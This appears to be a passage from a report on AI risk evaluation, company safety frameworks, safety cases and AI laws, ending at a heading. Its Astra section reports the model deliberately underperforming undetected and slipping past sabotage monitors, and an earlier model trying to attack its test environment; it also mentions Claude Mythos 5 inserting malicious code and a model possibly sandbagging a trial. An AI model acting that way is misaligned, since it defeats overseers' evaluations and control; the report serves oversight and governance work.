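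The analysis of a power network might start with an agent wrongly disconnecting a line. A neighbouring line overloads, the mobile phone network loses power, and the power company can't reach its repair crews, which prolongs the blackout. Spare lines, batteries at the phone masts and a plan for working without phones could each interrupt the sequence. The analyst would then look for a weakness these barriers share, as when several protection layers depend on one network connection.

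Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying a system's capability, autonomy, access and other properties into a single risk score, because one zero makes the whole score zero, even for a text-only model that can affect the world through its readers. This objection doesn't rule out the stage model, where a zero means that the attempt actually fails, but it shows why an analyst has to list the alternative routes before multiplying.

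Without probabilities, the method can reveal an overlooked route to disaster but can't show which of two routes deserves more money. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring smaller quantities, such as the chance that operators detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they can then stop it. If operators detect 90% of cases in time and can stop 80% of those, 28% of all cases get through.

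Looking only at a society's recovery rate can make a useful safeguard seem harmful. Suppose the society recovers from 90 of 100 severe disruptions, and the other ten cause permanent losses. A new safeguard then prevents 50 of the recoverable disruptions and two of those that would have caused permanent losses. Permanent losses fall from ten to eight, but the recovery rate also falls, from 90% to 83%, because the society now recovers from 40 of 48 disruptions.

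### What forecasters expected

Where records are missing, analysts must rely on expert judgement, and the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory offered a rare chance to check it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

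| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no detectable difference. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, though the groups are small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

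The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, counting accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

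Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group finishing. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from the original 0.3% to 0.7%. An increase of that size would result if about a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest, such as the risk of accidents in professional laboratories, stayed the same, though the forecasters may have reasoned quite differently.

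The survey is good evidence that informed people consider such trials relevant to outbreak risk. It also records in advance how much a given result should change their minds, which makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss later. Respondents expected modest progress in the repeat trial, with 7% of the AI group finishing in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

But the survey can't show that the risk is 0.3%. A 2028 without such an outbreak would be consistent with a risk of either 0.005% or 1%. The survey also doesn't show that better laboratory skills would cause the doubling. Models good enough to produce a fivefold uplift in laboratory work would probably also be better at planning and design, and the forecasters may have taken that into account. Their estimates moved closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's answers, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

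Forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory, but Parry and colleagues note that scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters predicted.

### Contaminated controls and recognised tests

A trial underestimates uplift if the control group also uses AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 20% succeed with it. If 30% of the control group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 13%, and the apparent uplift falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination among the main threats to such trials, along with effects that spread between participants and model updates mid-study.

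Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the internet group at Active Site. In an exit survey, four of that group's 76 members still reported occasionally using AI to help them study, and excluding these four changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without reporting it, but nearly everyone in the group would have had to use it to hide a true doubling completely.

Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A trial that uses today's internet as the baseline measures only what the model adds to current tools, so it could find little uplift even if a novice now has far more help than in 2021.

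A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it normally completes 60% of tasks but only 20% when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of its tests, it will score 40%. An evaluator who doesn't know which tests it recognised can't correct that score. In Anthropic's uplift trials with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, people's scores for written laboratory procedures rose by factors of 1.82 and 1.97, but the company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the model may have recognised the trial and underperformed. The trials were also small, so the dip could just as well be due to chance.

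OpenAI sensibly treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better tools and prompts may bring out abilities that the test missed. But the score isn't a lower bound on harm, since a model can do very well on written biology questions and a novice using it can still fail to keep cells alive.

### Reporting what a test did

Outsiders can look for these problems only if developers describe their tests in enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under the standard, developers should report, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of questions, the grading method, the uncertainty in the score and how human experts performed. They should also include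 a sample question and state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, including the one on evidence that would overturn the conclusions. The reports predate the standard, so they show developers' starting point rather than their current practice.

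A missing detail about a test can change what its results seem to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. When SecureBio, which created the test, used a harder version that requires the model to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

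When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend sharing them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body in the developer's report. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* similarly separates information that anyone may read, such as a study's main findings and limitations, from information that only trusted networks or private recipients should see, such as a model's specific vulnerabilities.

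STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test can get full marks. Its first version also leaves out trials with human participants, which provide the most direct evidence of uplift. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, says that evaluators should state a test's purpose and which uses of the model it is meant to inform. The electricity company, for example, would learn little about its scheduler from even a well-documented virology score.

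### How much harm counts as severe

Even a good estimate needs a threshold to compare it with. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harms include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses similar numbers but also counts serious injuries. Anterola and colleagues give the same threshold for New York's RAISE Act. An incident that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would meet California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's.

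OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets a much higher level.

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| California's SB 53 | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
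| Stix and colleagues' "bounded loss of control" | No separate figure | About $1.4 billion |
| Parry and colleagues' outbreak question | At least 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion |

An estimate made for one of these levels can't be used for another. The forecasters' 0.3% estimate is for an outbreak that would kill at least 2,000 times as many people as the 50-death threshold in California's law, so it is little help in estimating the chance of an incident that kills 51.

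Annual totals can mislead in the same way. Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted phishing does $19.2 billion of damage a year through 1.9 million thefts of about $10,000 each. That total is 19 times California's $1 billion legal threshold, but the threshold applies to a single incident, and each theft is far below it. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference.

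## Company rules that tie capability thresholds to safeguards

AI companies base their safety frameworks on what a model can do, not on estimates of the harm it would cause. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. The company has to decide what evidence would show that a model has reached a threshold, and which safeguards must then be in place. This process can fail because the tests may miss an ability, or the company may recognise it but accept safeguards that are too weak.

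### How OpenAI words its levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

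OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability level. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get the same performance from the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, including the scores, and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

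The Critical level for cybersecurity requires performance under close to real conditions. A model can reach it either by finding and exploiting zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Under this wording, it isn't enough to rebuild an attack on a published flaw, beat a practice target with its defences off, or succeed after an expert has picked out the promising lead. But the level describes a capability rather than a real-world effect, because a model could meet it on copies of real software in a test laboratory, with no security team watching.

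Similarly, to reach the High level for biology, a model need only give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. One way to reach Critical is for a model connected to laboratory equipment to complete the whole process of making a threat without human help. OpenAI leaves nuclear weapons out of its tracked categories, partly because a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

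Demanding wording can let serious risks fall below a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the Critical cyber level extremely high. The High level requires that AI has "automated" something, and the commentary warned that AI might give attackers a massive boost before then.

### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level to Astra, the model it released as GPT-6 Astra.

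| Date (2026) | Decision | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out the Critical level | A few days of internal tests, and expert assessments | Stricter isolation and monitoring; a pause for work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has slowed training | Those early results, and the Hugging Face incident | A two-week pause in some training, already over; the largest planned run and many other workloads still on hold |
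| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | Smaller-scale work under the stricter controls | New safety and security requirements for the training environment |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical level | Tests on recent flaws, and expert-led attacks on hardened software | Stronger refusals, misuse detection and monitoring, prepared for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model | Tests of refusals, behaviour and monitoring | Advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers |

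OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the confirmation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

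Both tests started from known flaws, so neither met the threshold's conditions. In expert-led assessments, Astra then found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer after the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

That is one browser and one operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" systems. It is also unclear from the announcement how much the experts helped. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of the threshold, but it applied the stricter label.

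The link from capability level to limits is looser. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI still described that revision as future work, while smaller-scale training continued. In its September account, OpenAI names two dangers the safeguards must cover, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model. It concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't say how much protection would be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the same omission in 2025, arguing that a framework with no stated level of assurance isn't much of a commitment.

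In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. The framework has no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether 91.5% was comfortable or marginal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The real odds should be lower because there are other defences, including classifiers that screen requests and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

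OpenAI tested for unauthorised action with a scenario modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave a model a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But when OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

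That affects both links, because capability tests depend on the model trying to succeed, and the safeguards depend partly on monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to give it time to harden its training systems. Because a serious breach and a possible Critical model arrived within weeks of each other, we can't tell from this case what the framework's threshold would have achieved alone.

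### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a certain level of ability, and to pause if it couldn't. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly for later.

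The company began loosening its rules on evidence in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its policy no longer specified tests in advance, because the best tests were changing too quickly to write into a policy. Instead, it required the company to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. That month it also amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. That may well be right, but the company made the change just before it first had to meet the standard.

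In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) explains that on 10 February 2026 it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway.

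Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company, and Anthropic cited RAND, which describes its own top security level as "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

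Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain little, which would probably require RAND's security level 4. Anthropic also now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models.

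Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, object most to the loss of the pause commitment, which makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the commitment was never firm, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones. They still mildly favour the new version because they prefer an honest account of a company's constraints to a promise it won't keep.

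That verdict depends on whether Anthropic would have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, so in their view little was lost. For anyone who believed the promise to pause, version 3 replaced a real limit with better reporting.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the damage its hacking ability could do. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a limited group of organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

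No threshold required the Mythos decision. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and version 3 dropped even the earlier references to them. Version 3.1, in the same month, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, and Anthropic used that freedom in the Mythos decision. The decision shows that a company can restrain itself without a rule, but it leaves outsiders with no stated conditions that would require Anthropic to do the same again or allow it to lift the restraint.

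The decision allowed time for repairs, but such abilities reached the market five months later, when OpenAI released Astra with a formal cyber threshold and restricted access to its strongest cyber functions. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, Anthropic didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause. A month earlier, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during AISI's test. The cyber safeguards were off, so the test doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, but it shows how much depends on those guardrails working.

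### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's next major threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. The first is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly a substantial cause.

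Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in that year, which would take three years at their normal rate.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that only labour speeds up. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so tripling the rate of progress requires nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, but settles on roughly ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally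 report a boost of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are uncertain because the first rests on a very simple model and the second on people's impressions of their own work.

In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

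Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

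The main public measurement is an index of test scores, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the growth rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

Observed progress doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because the best estimate is just below two and the interval extends well to either side. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has crossed it.

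In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had been observed to do.

The words "or expect" make this possible, and there is good reason to include them, because a company that waits for a clear measurement will act late if AI research is speeding itself up. But an expectation is the company's own forecast, which is even harder for outsiders to check than a score.

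Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to work such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical development activity, and to outside review of its Risk Reports, but doesn't oblige it to stop. RAND's level 4 is only a recommendation. Anthropic would have to delay a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match the model, or that every competitor about to match it had strong safety measures and Anthropic's were weaker.

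OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a stronger response than Anthropic's threshold but is harder to reach. OpenAI must halt development until suitable safeguards exist, but only if it has a superhuman research agent or has sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A company improving its models twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the speed in OpenAI's.

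### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind (2025) bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs tests meant to give early warning before a model reaches one of these levels. It then assesses the model's abilities more broadly and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

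Google DeepMind applies some safety and security measures during normal development, before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches that level, the company reviews a detailed argument that the risk is manageable before releasing it. For AI research abilities, large-scale use inside the company needs the same review. Like version 3 of Anthropic's policy, this asks for an argument more than a fixed list of controls. Starting early avoids the disruption OpenAI had in August, when it discovered a possible Critical model and had to halt work that fell short of the new controls. But here too, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

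### The company as its own judge

All three frameworks face the objection that the company sets the threshold, judges the evidence and judges its own safeguards, while standing to lose money from a strict judgment. Anthropic's changes to its framework give this objection some support. It narrowed a security standard in the same month it first applied it, and it removed a research threshold that it was finding hard to show its models hadn't reached. In July 2026 it clarified that the remaining research threshold doesn't count AI's help if that help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic gave a defensible reason for each change, but an independent judge would probably have asked to see the case for it before it took effect.

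Williams and Freund describe the problem as Anthropic "grading its own homework". They also report a subtler difficulty that Anthropic raised about its old policy. The more burdensome the requirements a threshold triggers, the stronger the incentive not to find that a model has crossed it. Softer requirements make an honest declaration easier, but also less useful. Anthropic's November declaration fits this pattern, since it required no pause.

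Companies have restrained themselves at real cost, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and these cases count against the cynical view that frameworks are only publicity. But the companies acted at their own discretion, which they could also use to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, determine that the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it met the last two conditions. OpenAI also told the government about Astra's planned delay voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

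Outsiders lack the evidence to make the first judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Someone inside the company therefore has to judge first, which leaves open who checks that judgement.

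Anthropic has let METR do some of that checking. In March, after reading an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The February report relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence of the overall risk because, among other problems, its sample was small and its questions were coarse. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic again, this time about whether the July models had crossed the threshold. METR published this disagreement in the same week as Anthropic's S-1 filing, which is some evidence that METR doesn't soften its reviews to suit the company.

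Its independence has limits, though. METR took no payment for the November work, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Readers can therefore rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, but they can't check the reasoning behind it.

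METR also had no power to change any decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do in response. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

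Anthropic accepts much of the objection. In its policy, the company says it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

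## Safety cases, audits and law

To judge whether a system is safe, a third party needs a written argument it can check. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power provide this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and divided a safety case into a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose the claim is that a robot can't leave a warehouse. The evidence is that the only door is 80 cm wide and the robot is at least 95 cm across in every direction. The argument is that a rigid object can't pass through a gap narrower than itself. The claim also depends on stated conditions, such as nobody widening the door or taking the robot apart.

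An aircraft maker can rely on its safety case until the design changes, because the aircraft's software stays frozen after certification. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and they keep changing it. A firm that rents a model from another company may not know when the model changes. Lee and colleagues therefore want each safety case to list the changes that require new evidence. At most 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring of the system in use.

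### What a claim rests on

Lee and colleagues' January 2026 taxonomy groups claims by what makes the system safe. The model may be unable to do harm, its access or tools may be too restricted for it to do harm, or it may be safe only within a defined operating range.

| Basis of the claim | Example | Supporting evidence | Change that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't write a working attack on the firm's database | Skilled testers fail to get one, even with the best tools and further training | A stronger model, more training or better tools |
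| Restricted access or tools | The agent can't reach the internet | Network settings, permission records and failed attempts to get out | A new connection, credential or tool |
| Operating range | The agent is safe when authorised staff give it text from internal sources | Tests across that range, and proof that the system stops when it leaves the range | A new kind of input, user or task, or a faulty detector |

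An inability claim, if true, is the most reassuring because it would hold even if somebody stole the model weights, but it is hard to support. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts.

Lee and colleagues also put trained refusals in the inability category, but a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and further training can remove the refusal. Failed jailbreaks are evidence about one version of a model under the attacks that testers tried, so they can't show that the model would stay harmless after any modification.

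A safety claim based on restricted access can hold even if the model is dangerous. In the taxonomy's example, the developer argues that the system can't use its harmful capabilities, that nobody will modify it to make that possible, and that nobody will steal its weights. The developer therefore needs evidence about weight security and future changes as well as about the sandbox. The reasoning can be simple, since a system with no outside connection can't send data out. The difficult part is showing that there is no connection, because the July 2026 breach began in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

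An operating range is easy to define, but a system can easily leave it. Some systems have a detector that stops the work or hands it to a person when conditions fall outside the range. If an agent leaves its range 20 times a year and the detector catches 95% of those cases, the agent will work outside its range about once a year without anyone knowing.

When nobody can say what a correct result would be, a safety case can claim only that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues applied this approach to a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency was 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the model. If those are percentages of tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. Low inconsistency also doesn't show that the reviews were accurate, since a person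 and a model can agree on a bad supplier.

### A safety case for production data

Suppose the biotechnology firm that tested batch 12 uses an agent to review test results and wants to claim that "this agent cannot alter production data", meaning the live records that scientists rely on.

The firm first has to define "alter", which here means adding, changing or deleting records, whether the agent does so itself or through another program. The definition excludes edits that a scientist makes after reading the agent's report. The firm also lists the agent's software version, accounts, tools and connections, because the claim applies only to that configuration.

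The argument is that, to change a record, the agent needs both a route to the database and an account that can write to it. If every route ends at a read-only account, the agent can't change any records.

| Evidence | What the firm collects | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Permission records | An export from the live database of what each of the agent's accounts may do, and a search for credentials in files the agent can read | An outdated design document, or a forgotten token |
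| Boundary tests | Attempts to add, change and delete a dummy record by every route from the agent's environment | A setting that looks right but doesn't work |
| Change control | A log of approved settings, and a program that suspends the agent if the actual settings differ | A change that somebody made after the tests |

The boundary tests need a control. The firm should make the same attempts from an account that has permission to write to the database, and those attempts should succeed. Otherwise, a failed attempt might only mean the database was offline.

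A month later, the firm connects the agent to its messaging service so that the agent can alert staff to problems. A program in that service already watches one channel for messages such as "mark batch 12 clean" and updates the database through its own account, which has write access. The agent can now alter production data by posting a message in that channel. The argument no longer holds, even though the agent's database account is still read-only and the old boundary tests, which cover only the old routes, still pass.

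Change control that covers only database accounts would miss this. If it also covers connectors, it suspends the agent until somebody has traced what a message can trigger. The firm could then restrict the agent to a channel that no program reads, which would restore the original claim. Or it could require a scientist to approve each update. The claim would then be that the agent can't alter production data without approval, and the firm would need evidence that scientists review the updates properly.

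### Laws already passed

California's SB 53 doesn't require a safety case like this one. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

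These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, their capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and how they secure unreleased model weights. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far they involved outside evaluators.

SB 53 legally requires a company to keep the promises in its safety framework, but lets the company choose them. The company can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require any particular limit or outside test. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. The maximum penalty is $1 million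 per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but defines them narrowly. An incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A costly break-in at another company could fall outside this definition. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports closing this gap by requiring prompt notice to any organisation whose security a model has breached.

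New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature approved in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor signed amendments in March that align the act with California's law. As amended, the act will mainly require developers to publish a framework and follow it.

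The main difference is that New York is setting up an office to administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, will be able to make rules. Those rules could make developers' duties more specific without a new act.

Illinois has gone further on outside checks with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on 6 July (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

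The European Union's AI Act is binding and more demanding. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to test its models, decide for itself in advance what level of risk it will accept, and not go ahead if a model exceeds that level. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report, close to a safety case, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

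Companies can address several of these requirements in one document. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet both SB 53 and the Code.

### The White House Accord

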